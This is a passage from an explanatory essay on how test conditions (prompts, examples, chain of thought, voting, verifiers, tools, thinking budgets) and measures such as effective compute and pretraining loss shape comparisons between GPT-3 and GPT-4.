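Models also have to learn to use the letters. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training and found that with lettered options it did no better than chance on MMLU until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion in total. It was a much larger model trained on different text, so the threshold may not apply to it, but its scores look like those of a model that had not learned the format. Strong models, by contrast, do worse without the letters. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter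 version scored 93.7% on ARC's hard questions with letters and only 69.0% by the probability method.

Gu and colleagues therefore recommend testing every model both ways and keeping the better score. This supports using the 14-point gap for HellaSwag, although GPT-4 has no published score by the probability method.

There is still a good case for scoring the written answer, because people who use a chatbot see its text and not its probabilities, and the two can disagree. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that first-token probabilities often don't match the model's written answer, especially after fine-tuning on conversations or safety data. Lettered options are a weakness with either scoring method. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models can often answer popular benchmark questions from the options alone, without seeing the question.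 It recommends removing the options and having a second model compare the first model's free answer with the correct one. On two hard benchmarks, the second model's grades agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another.

The 14-point gap better reflects what GPT-3 had learned about everyday situations, while the 70-point gap is closer to what someone would have noticed if they gave both models the same multiple-choice quiz.

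### Examples, wording and randomness

Solved examples in the prompt help a model with the format, and weaker models gain more from them. Zheng and colleagues varied the number of examples on HellaSwag for code-davinci-002 (the GPT-3.5 base model) and GPT-4:

| Solved examples | code-davinci-002 (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.2 | 79.4 | 40 |
| 1 | 56.4 | 92.4 | 36 |
| 10 | 73.4 | 92.5 | 19 |

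They did not run this test on davinci, but older results show a similar effect. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, GPT-Fathom reports 53.6% for GPT-3 and 78.6% for GPT-4, both with one example. In the original 2020 tests, GPT-3 scored 86.4% with several examples written as fill-in-the-blank exercises, which is higher than GPT-4's score with one example. That doesn't make GPT-3 the better model at this task, since GPT-4 would probably also have gained from more examples. But the 25-point gap in GPT-Fathom is weak evidence of how well either model could predict a word.

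Wording can matter even more than examples. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested 16 phrases at the start of answers by text-davinci-002, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model. The test was MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps. The model solved 17.7% of the problems without any phrase, 78.7% with "Let's think step by step", 57.5% with "Let's think", and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!"

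Some models are sensitive even to prompt changes that ought to make no difference. When Zheng and colleagues slightly changed the prompt's layout, Llama 2-70B's score on TriviaQA fell from 74.0% to 55.5%, while GPT-4's moved by 0.3 points.

Temperature, a setting for how randomly the software picks each token, also affected some models much more than others. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut code-davinci-002's score on GSM8K from 60.2% to 31.2%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model tuned for conversation, lost less than one percentage point.

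In all these cases, poor conditions hurt the weaker or untuned model more, so a careless test is likely to exaggerate GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.

### Writing out the reasoning

A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token. If it has to answer immediately, it must solve the whole problem in the calculation for one or two tokens. A chain of thought gives it more tokens to calculate with, and the text stores the intermediate results. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports that a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, fine-tuned on GSM8K, solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its working and 5.2% when it gave only the answer.

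The same can be done with a prompt, by including the reasoning in the solved examples. Zheng and colleagues compared scores with and without it:

| Benchmark | code-davinci-002, answer only | code-davinci-002, with reasoning | GPT-4, answer only | GPT-4, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (8 examples) | 18.3 | 60.2 | 45.7 | 92.1 |
| BBH (3 examples) | 52.8 | 71.6 | 70.8 | 84.9 |
| MMLU (5 examples) | 68.3 | 62.8 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

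Writing out the reasoning raised both models' scores on GSM8K by more than 40 points, but widened the gap between them only from 27 points to 32. On BBH, it narrowed the gap from 18 points to 13.

Reasoning slightly lowered both scores on MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge. Reasoning usually can't supply a fact that a model hasn't learned, and a longer answer has more room for mistakes. Kojima and colleagues found a similar drop on a test of common sense, where text-davinci-002 sometimes produced sensible reasoning and then gave two or three options instead of one.

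### Many attempts, tools and agents

Majority voting is the simplest way to choose among many answers to the same problem. The model writes several chains of thought, with some randomness so that they differ, and the most common final answer is chosen. Kojima and colleagues report that voting over 40 attempts raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 43.0% to 70.1%. Voting needs no answer key, but it works only if the right answer is the most common one.

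Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a second model to choose among GPT-3's solutions to math problems. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on GSM8K's training problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and marked every solution right or wrong by its final answer. They used these solutions to train the second model, called a verifier, to estimate how likely a solution was to be correct. In the test, GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and the verifier picked one. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. But with the 6-billion-parameter model, generating more than about 400 solutions per problem lowered the score, apparently because a larger set was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rated highly.

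The full-size GPT-3 scored 12.1% on GSM8K in GPT-Fathom, which used only a prompt. According to figures that Kojima and colleagues quote, it scored 33% after fine-tuning and 55% after a verifier was added.

Cobbe and colleagues also used a deliberately naive extrapolation to estimate that a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to reach 80% with fine-tuning alone. GPT-4 reached 92% less than two years later, so extrapolating from a trend measured under one set of conditions predicted later progress poorly.

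Their models also used a calculator, which filled in the result whenever a model wrote a calculation in a special notation. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, could call a search engine, a calendar and a translation system as well. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* that Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute.

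Tools don't always help. In September 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested the version of GPT-4 in ChatGPT with and without Code Interpreter, which lets the model run programs. With the tool, GPT-4 scored about the same on HumanEval (85.2%, against 84.8% without it) and lower on GSM8K (72.0%, against 79.8%).

An agent scaffold is a program that calls a model repeatedly, splits a task into parts, stores notes and gives the model a chance to fix its mistakes. To compare scaffolds with other methods, Davidson and colleagues convert each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain:

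$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Davidson and colleagues express the gain from a method as the number of times more compute it would have taken to train a model that does equally well without it. Most of the methods they surveyed had a gain above 5. A scaffold called LATS had a gain of more than 10 on HumanEval, but running it cost about 80 times as much as asking the model directly, and that gain doesn't mean the model improved as much at anything else. Davidson and colleagues took the underlying scores from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single figure.

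### Scores that depend on thinking time

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought without any special prompt. Neither GPT-3 nor the first GPT-4 worked this way. With a reasoning model, the tester must also decide how long it may think. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns that a single "budget" figure can describe very different procedures, since a tester can spend the same compute on one long chain, a vote among many short ones, or a search through partial solutions.

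Extra thinking helps much more on some tests than on others. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) plotted accuracy against the compute used to answer for 19 open models. Accuracy levelled off early on GSM8K and on MATH500, a selection of competition problems. It kept rising up to much higher levels of compute on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. But each point on those graphs is a different model, so part of the rise comes from better models rather than longer thinking.

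Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute measured the effect within individual models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than testers normally allow. When a model ran short of space, it summarised its earlier work and carried on. It could also submit an answer, think again and submit another. For each benchmark they drew a curve of the average score after $t$ tokens:

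$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

Here $s_i$ is the best score run $i$ achieved, $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The table shows how much the average score rose when runs continued beyond the usual budget.

| Benchmark | Task | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Gain (points) |
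|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

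The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous. A run got credit for any correct submission, even if the model later submitted a different answer, and in half of the runs the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Part of the gain there came from guessing until an answer was right, which helps real users only if they can check the answers too, and often they can't.

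On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the newer ones. A test with a small budget would therefore have understated the newer models' advantage.

McFadyen and colleagues also split the same budget among ten independent runs and counted a problem as solved if any run solved it. This raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Older models tended to gain more from the split than newer ones on all five benchmarks, and three of the newest models did worse with it on FrontierMath. If this pattern holds more widely, long thinking should widen the gap between an old model and a new one, while many short attempts should narrow it.

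### Equal cost or best effort

Two models' curves can be far apart at one budget and close together, or even crossed, at another. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole curve and comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. A customer choosing between two models needs to know how they compare at equal cost. Comparing them at best effort, where each model gets whatever brings out its highest score, suits someone who wants to know what a model makes possible, including what a well-funded criminal could do with it.

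The gap on HumanEval depends on how many attempts each model gets. In GPT-Fathom, GPT-4 solved 66.3% of the problems with one attempt each, and code-davinci-002 solved 24.2%. With ten attempts per problem, code-davinci-002 solved 68.9% at least once. If an attempt with GPT-4 cost ten times as much (an invented figure, for easy arithmetic), the older model would do slightly better for the same money. The extra attempts help only because HumanEval's tests can identify a correct program.

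For GPT-3 itself, the published results on GSM8K allow a rougher comparison:

| How GPT-3 answered | GPT-3 (%) | GPT-4's lead with reasoning (points) | GPT-4's lead without reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with reasoning | 12.1 | 80 | 34 |
| After fine-tuning on GSM8K | 33 | 59 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned, with a verifier choosing among 100 solutions | 55 | 37 | −9 |

GPT-3 with every available aid did better than GPT-4 did when it had to answer immediately. The comparison shows how much the test conditions can change the result, although that isn't a realistic way to use GPT-4 for arithmetic. Fine-tuning on GSM8K doesn't give GPT-3 an unfair advantage, because OpenAI included some of the same training problems in GPT-4's pretraining data. Letting GPT-3 generate 100 solutions is harder to justify, since Davidson and colleagues estimate that running a verifier like this takes about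 200 times as much compute as producing a single answer.

If both models used the best method that researchers have reported for GPT-3, the gap on GSM8K would be at most 45 points, because GPT-4 can't score above 100%. GPT-Fathom reports a gap of 80 points.

### What is fair to GPT-3?

Researchers discovered many of these methods after OpenAI released GPT-3. Chain-of-thought prompting became widely known only in 2022. That spring, Kojima and colleagues tried it on GPT-3 models of four sizes and on text-davinci-002. The table gives the percentage of MultiArith problems that each model solved.

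| Prompt | GPT-3, 0.3 billion | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 6.7 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion (davinci) | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 17.7 |
| Eight solved examples | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 33.7 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 78.7 |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 4.3 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 44.3 | 93.0 |

With the prompts that were standard in 2020, davinci looked almost incapable of this kind of arithmetic. Better prompts raised its score to 44.3% without further training, so the model already had an ability that nobody yet knew how to bring out.

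Whether to test GPT-3 with methods discovered after its release depends on the question. Someone measuring how much the available technology improved between 2020 and 2023 should test each model with the methods of its own time, because discovering better methods was part of the progress. To measure only how much better the newer model was, they should use the best known methods on both.

Using later methods on both models doesn't necessarily help the older one catch up. The reasoning examples did almost nothing for the three smaller GPT-3s, and they helped text-davinci-002 more than davinci, widening the gap between the two from 14 points with the question alone to 49. Davidson and colleagues note that many methods start to work only once a model is large enough. A long chain of thought may just give a weak model more chances to make a mistake.

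Some of a model's limits remain no matter how it is prompted. GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, including the prompt, so it could not have reasoned in one stretch for the tens of thousands of tokens that a reasoning model may use. A scaffold could have passed summaries from one call to the next, but this would have worked only if GPT-3 wrote good summaries.

GPT-3's base model, davinci, had trouble with lettered options, but a little fine-tuning can teach a model that format. Text-davinci-001, a fine-tuned version of davinci, scored 17 points higher than davinci on ARC's hard questions, and some of that gain probably came from knowledge that davinci already had.

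Any score for an old model is therefore a lower bound on what it could do. GPT-3's scores are probably further below its real limit than GPT-4's are, because GPT-3 depended more on the prompt and had no tuning. OpenAI has withdrawn davinci, so only OpenAI could still test GPT-3 with the methods of 2026.

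## How do the separate gains combine?

GPT-4 had more compute than GPT-3, different training text, human feedback and better prompting methods, and each of these can raise a score by itself. Adding up the separate gains doesn't give the size of the whole step, because the value of one change often depends on the others. In an interview from the week of GPT-4's release (*Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*), Altman said OpenAI was good at finding "a lot of small wins" and multiplying them together. He said the company had done hundreds of complicated things, though outsiders might think it had done one big thing.

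Gains that multiply build up quickly. Ten improvements of 20% each make something 6.2 times as good, whereas adding the percentages gives only 3 times. But Altman didn't say what he was multiplying. Most likely he meant the efficiency of training, since researchers often judge a new method by how much compute it saves, and one method can reduce the compute still needed after another has been applied. He can't have meant test scores, because they stop at 100%, but he could have meant a model's odds of success, which have no upper limit.

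### Points or odds?

Whether two gains add, multiply or interfere with each other depends partly on the scale used to measure them. Zheng and colleagues' results show this well, because they tested an older and a newer model, each with and without chain of thought. The older model is code-davinci-002, the GPT-3.5 base model, because they didn't run this test on GPT-3.

The table uses the two models' scores on GSM8K and BBH to express each gain in four ways. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 80% means odds of 4.

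| Effect of writing out the reasoning | GSM8K, code-davinci-002 | GSM8K, GPT-4 | BBH, code-davinci-002 | BBH, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score (%) | 18.3 to 60.2 | 45.7 to 92.1 | 52.8 to 71.6 | 70.8 to 84.9 |
| Points added | 41.9 | 46.4 | 18.8 | 14.1 |
| Score multiplied by | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Share of errors removed | 51% | 85% | 40% | 48% |
| Odds multiplied by | 6.8 | 13.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

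Written reasoning helped the two models almost equally on GSM8K when measured in points. It helped GPT-4 twice as much when measured in odds, but less when measured as a multiple of the original score. On BBH, the gains differ in points but are nearly identical in odds. The effects of a better model and written reasoning therefore appear to multiply on BBH and strengthen each other on GSM8K if measured in odds, but to nearly add on GSM8K and partly overlap on BBH if measured in points.

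The odds scale has a good argument behind it. Suppose each question has a difficulty, and a model's chance of answering it depends only on how far the model's ability exceeds that difficulty:

$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \text{ability} - \text{difficulty}$$

If ability is measured in log-odds, a change that adds a fixed amount to it multiplies the odds of a correct answer on every question by the same factor, however strong the model already was. Comparing odds avoids the problem that a model scoring 92% has only 8 percentage points left to gain.

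But a benchmark score is an average over easy and hard questions, and the average doesn't follow the formula. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering half of a test's questions correctly and a 1% chance on the rest, so it scores 25.5%. If an improvement multiplies the odds on every question by 10, the score rises to 50%, but the odds calculated from the scores rise only 2.9 times. The matching figures on BBH could therefore be partly a coincidence.

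GPT-4's large gain on GSM8K may also have a cause unrelated to scales. Reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 13.9 for GPT-4, compared with 4.9 to 7.8 for the four GPT-3.5 models that Zheng and colleagues tested. GPT-4's pretraining data included GSM8K practice problems with worked solutions, so it may have gained more because it had been trained on that kind of reasoning.

### Who gets the credit depends on the order

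When gains interact, there is no single correct way to divide the credit for a final score. The phrase "Let's think step by step" is an extreme case. In the arithmetic test by Kojima and colleagues, davinci scored 3.3% without the phrase and 19.0% with it, while text-davinci-002 scored 17.7% and 78.7%. The total gain, from davinci without the phrase to text-davinci-002 with it, is 75.4 points. The phrase accounts for 15.7 of those points (21%) if it is added before the switch to the better model, and 61.0 (81%) if it is added after.

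The same thing happens with GPT-3 and GPT-4 themselves. These are their MMLU scores before and after tuning:

| | Base model (%) | Tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci and text-davinci-001) | 34.3 | 46.7 |
| GPT-4 (base version and gpt-4-0314) | 86.4 | 83.7 |

How much tuning contributed to the 49-point gap between davinci and gpt-4-0314 depends on the order in which the changes are counted. Tuning adds 12 points if it is counted first, starting from GPT-3, but takes away 3 if it is counted after the better pretraining. The second figure is a little uncertain, because the score for GPT-4's base version comes from OpenAI's own test and the others come from GPT-Fathom. OpenAI also tuned the two models by different methods, so "tuning" doesn't mean quite the same thing in both calculations.

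A common solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a cause's contribution over every possible order. For two causes, $A$ and $B$, the credit for $A$ is

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s_A - s_0) + (s_{AB} - s_B)\big]$$

where $s_0$ is the score with neither change, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores with one, and $s_{AB}$ is the score with both. On MMLU, this gives tuning about 5 of the 49 points and better pretraining the other 44 or 45. The credits always add up to the total, which makes the rule useful for bookkeeping, but the average hides the most interesting fact in the table, which is that tuning helped the weak model and did nothing for the strong one.

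The rule also needs scores for every combination of causes. If the causes are compute, training text, network design, tuning and prompting, there are 32 combinations, including a model with GPT-4's compute trained on GPT-3's text. OpenAI may have trained small versions of some of them, but it hasn't published any results. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much each cause contributed to the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and any specific figure, such as 40% from data, is a guess.

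### Compute as a common currency

One way to compare gains measured on different scales is to convert each into the increase in training compute that would produce the same improvement. Davidson and colleagues call this the compute-equivalent gain, and estimate that it is more than 20-fold for some techniques.

Other results can be converted in the same way. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same number of tokens, so a GPT-3 with 30 times as many parameters took about 30 times the compute. This puts several techniques on one scale:

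| Technique | Measured by | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | GSM8K | about 30 |
| Toolformer's search engine, calculator and other tools | Facts, mathematics and dates | over 20 |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | HumanEval | over 10 |
| InstructGPT's tuning | Preferences of human raters | over 135 |
| RLHF on GPT-4 | 28 sets of exam questions | about 1 |

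Multiplying these figures gives more than 800,000, but no model improved that much on any task. Each figure applies to only one kind of test. InstructGPT's tuning was equivalent to using 135 times the compute when measured by how useful people found its replies, but similar tuning barely improved GPT-4's exam results. Even on a single test, two techniques may fix the same mistakes. A calculator prevents arithmetic errors and a verifier rejects solutions that contain them, so using both should help less than multiplying their gains would suggest.

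Researchers use effective compute for the same idea applied to training methods as a whole. It is the compute an older method would have needed to match a newer model:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{actual compute} \times \text{efficiency gain}$$

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to show how a company could calculate the efficiency gain. Suppose the company trains a model in 2026 with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and the scaling curve for its 2025 methods shows that they would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the model's performance. The efficiency gain is then about 3.

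The company would measure a different gain if it tried the 2026 methods on a model of the 2025 size, because some methods help large models more than small ones. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at $10^{20}$ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at $10^{25}$. A comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-4 therefore has at least two defensible answers, one for GPT-4's methods with GPT-3's compute and one for GPT-3's methods with GPT-4's compute.

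The balance between model size and training text is a real example of such a method. GPT-3 was too large for its training text. By the Chinchilla formula with the corrected constants, a model with 20 tokens per parameter could have matched its loss with about 1.6 times less compute. If OpenAI had then used 80 times GPT-3's compute and kept following its 2020 advice to spend most of the increase on size, that factor would have grown to about 5. With DeepMind's original constants, the two factors are 2.6 and 12. And if OpenAI had enlarged GPT-3 without giving it any more text, no amount of compute would have matched a well-trained later model, so the efficiency gain would have been infinite. An estimate of effective compute therefore has to specify what can change when the older method is scaled up.

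### How fast did training methods improve?

Estimates for the whole field vary widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected over 200 published measurements of loss on standard collections of text from 2012 to 2023. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every 8 months is a gain of roughly 2.8 times a year.

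*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) starts from benchmark results instead. It first combines many benchmarks into one capability score for each model, and then relates that score, $C$, to training compute, $F$:

$$C = k \log F + b$$

The constant $k$ gives the benefit of more compute, and $b$ covers everything else, including better methods. If better methods raise $b$ by an amount $\Delta b$ in a year, a developer can reach the same score with less compute, by a factor of

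$$\frac{F_{\text{old}}}{F_{\text{new}}} = e^{\Delta b / k}$$

when the logarithm is the natural one. The paper's estimate is a factor of about 6 a year, but its range runs from 1 to 50. At the bottom of the range methods did not improve at all, and at the top the compute needed for a given score halved about every nine weeks.

Benchmarks will probably give a higher figure than loss. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raise benchmark scores but don't affect a base model's loss. Training on questions like those in the benchmarks also raises scores, and some of that increase is not a real saving in compute.

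Both approaches usually treat an efficiency gain as the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The work by Ho and colleagues implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To see where that gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time. Together, these accounted for a gain of less than 10-fold. Adding others from published research still left the total below 100-fold.

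Most of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues compared networks of different sizes. The main cause was the change from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to transformers. The advantage of transformers grows with compute, so it is much larger in large models than in small experiments. With this included, the researchers could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold.

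GPT-3 and GPT-4 are both transformers, so GPT-3 already had the improvement responsible for most of the field's measured progress since 2012. Applying the field's average rate of progress to the years between the two models may therefore overstate how much OpenAI's methods improved. However, the better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which also matters more at large scale, did come after GPT-3.

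### Aschenbrenner's sum

The best-known attempt to total the gains is in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so that gains that multiply can be added. He estimates that actual compute grew by 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or roughly 30 to 100 times. For training efficiency, he uses a long-run trend of about half an order of magnitude a year. He treats chat tuning, chain of thought and tools as a separate kind of gain, which he calls "unhobbling", and gives no total for it.

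He also makes a rough guess from prices that perhaps half of the increase in effective compute came from better methods. GPT-4 cost customers about as much per token at launch as GPT-3 had, despite being far better. If he means half of the orders of magnitude, the total increase is 3 to 4 orders of magnitude, or 1,000 to 10,000 times GPT-3's compute.

The price argument is weak, as Aschenbrenner partly concedes by calling it naive. The price of running a model depends on the chips, the company's profit margin and the number of parameters active for each token. OpenAI could have kept the price steady by moving to newer chips, without training any more efficiently.

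The trends give another way to estimate the total. Altman told Fridman that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 "last summer", meaning 2022, a little over two years after GPT-3's release. The table below assumes 2.2 years of progress and a 60 to 110 times increase in actual compute. The compute range depends on unconfirmed reports about GPT-4's training.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Gain over 2.2 years | GPT-4's effective compute, as a multiple of GPT-3's |
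|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom of the *Rosetta Stone* range) | 1 | 60–110 |
| 2.8 (Ho and colleagues) | 10 | 600–1,100 |
| 6 (*Rosetta Stone* estimate) | 50 | 3,000–6,000 |
| 50 (top of the *Rosetta Stone* range) | 5,500 | 330,000–600,000 |

Aschenbrenner's total is compatible with both central estimates, but so are many other totals. A figure of about a thousand is reasonable, and one ten times higher is hard to rule out. Adding his "unhobbling" to a total based on the *Rosetta Stone* rate would double-count much of the benefit of tuning, which benchmark scores already include.

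Effective compute describes how much compute it would have taken to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the older methods. In the *Rosetta Stone* formula, each thousandfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the capability score, so even an exact thousandfold figure wouldn't mean that GPT-4 was a thousand times as capable.

### Loss as the other currency

Pretraining loss is attractive for the opposite reason. It measures what a base model has learned, without requiring the model to follow instructions or put an answer in the right form. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how researchers calculate it. They take a text the model hasn't seen, look up the probability $p_i$ the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

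$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

This number is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is $e^L$. A perplexity of 2.5 means the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

Loss also changes smoothly, which is why OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller models. The company made a similar forecast for part of HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted the average logarithm of the success rate instead of the success rate. On that scale, going from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 100 counts as much as going from one in 100 to certain success, so improvement is measurable long before the ordinary score rises noticeably above zero. The forecast was accurate for most of the problems it covered, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest ones.

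Until recently OpenAI had shown GPT-4's loss only on a graph. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist published the losses of its base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only make use of the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, and that laboratories should compare their models by loss. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, the record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code.

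The record therefore includes GPT-4 but not GPT-3. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. This means the typical (geometric average) probability the model gave the correct next token rose from 37% to 40%. That seems like a small change, given how far apart the two models were on the bar exam.

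A model can get much better at programming while its average loss barely changes, because most tokens in a program are easy to predict. Suppose that one token in a thousand determines whether a solution is right. If a new model raises the probability of that token from 1% to 90% and changes nothing else, the average loss falls by only 0.0045 nats per token.

Other sources can't fill in GPT-3's missing entry. Brown and colleagues published a curve that puts GPT-3's loss at about 1.7, but that is for ordinary web text. GPT-4's 0.91 is for code, which is usually more predictable than prose, so the difference between the two figures would partly reflect the kind of text. The two models also split text into tokens differently. If a new tokenizer uses 10% fewer tokens for the same text, each token carries more information, and the loss per token rises by 11% even if the model predicts the text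 equally well. OpenAI could make a fair comparison by running davinci on the same code and dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters.

Tokenizers are less of a problem for the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on Pachocki's post, warns that the record may not correct for a change of tokenizer, but that change came with GPT-4o, a year after GPT-4. The commentary also notes that OpenAI admits the code sample is small.

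Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses. On average, the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The decline in the first period was uneven. The drop of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 equals more than three and a half years of decline at the average rate, and Don't Worry About the Vase points out that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of the decline in that period came in the step to GPT-4, at least if GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, is excluded.

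The acceleration in 2026 may also be less sudden than it looks. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objects that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that a model released around March 2026 combined two years of research. If so, many small gains arrived at once, and the release date is a poor guide to when researchers found them. GPT-4 similarly combined many gains, since OpenAI released it nearly three years after GPT-3.

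### What loss misses

The flat stretch after GPT-4 is also the best evidence that loss is an incomplete measure. GPT-5.2 was much more capable than GPT-4, but its base model was hardly better at predicting code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an overall capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

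Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, so it can't reflect anything that stage adds, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss also leaves out the effects of prompts, tools and thinking time. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI notes that chain of thought doesn't lower a model's perplexity. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling laws, still considers loss an excellent research tool.

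How much of recent progress does this leave out? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated it for 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted an equation of the form

$$\text{capability score} = a + \beta_1 L + \beta_2 t$$

where $L$ is the base model's loss, corrected for the tokenizer, and $t$ is the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about half of the progress (between 35% and 75%) came from something other than better prediction. The result was nearly the same whether he measured loss on code, on web pages or on a mixture of other text, which weakens the objection that OpenAI's record is misleading because it uses only code.

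The equation assumes that the gains from the two kinds of progress can be added together. It has no term for any tendency of reinforcement learning to help stronger base models more. If that tendency exists, the division into halves depends on which models were in the sample. The result also does not apply directly to the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because reasoning models came later. Pretraining probably accounted for a larger share of that improvement, judging by how little tuning added to GPT-4's exam scores.

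A model's loss can also rise without the model becoming less useful. Ivanov's example is a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that text a probability of zero, but it could still solve nearly any problem. Fine-tuning has a milder version of this effect because it moves a model away from imitating ordinary text. Researchers should therefore compare losses only between base models, which here means comparing davinci with GPT-4's unreleased base version rather than with gpt-4-0314.

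### Compute thresholds in law

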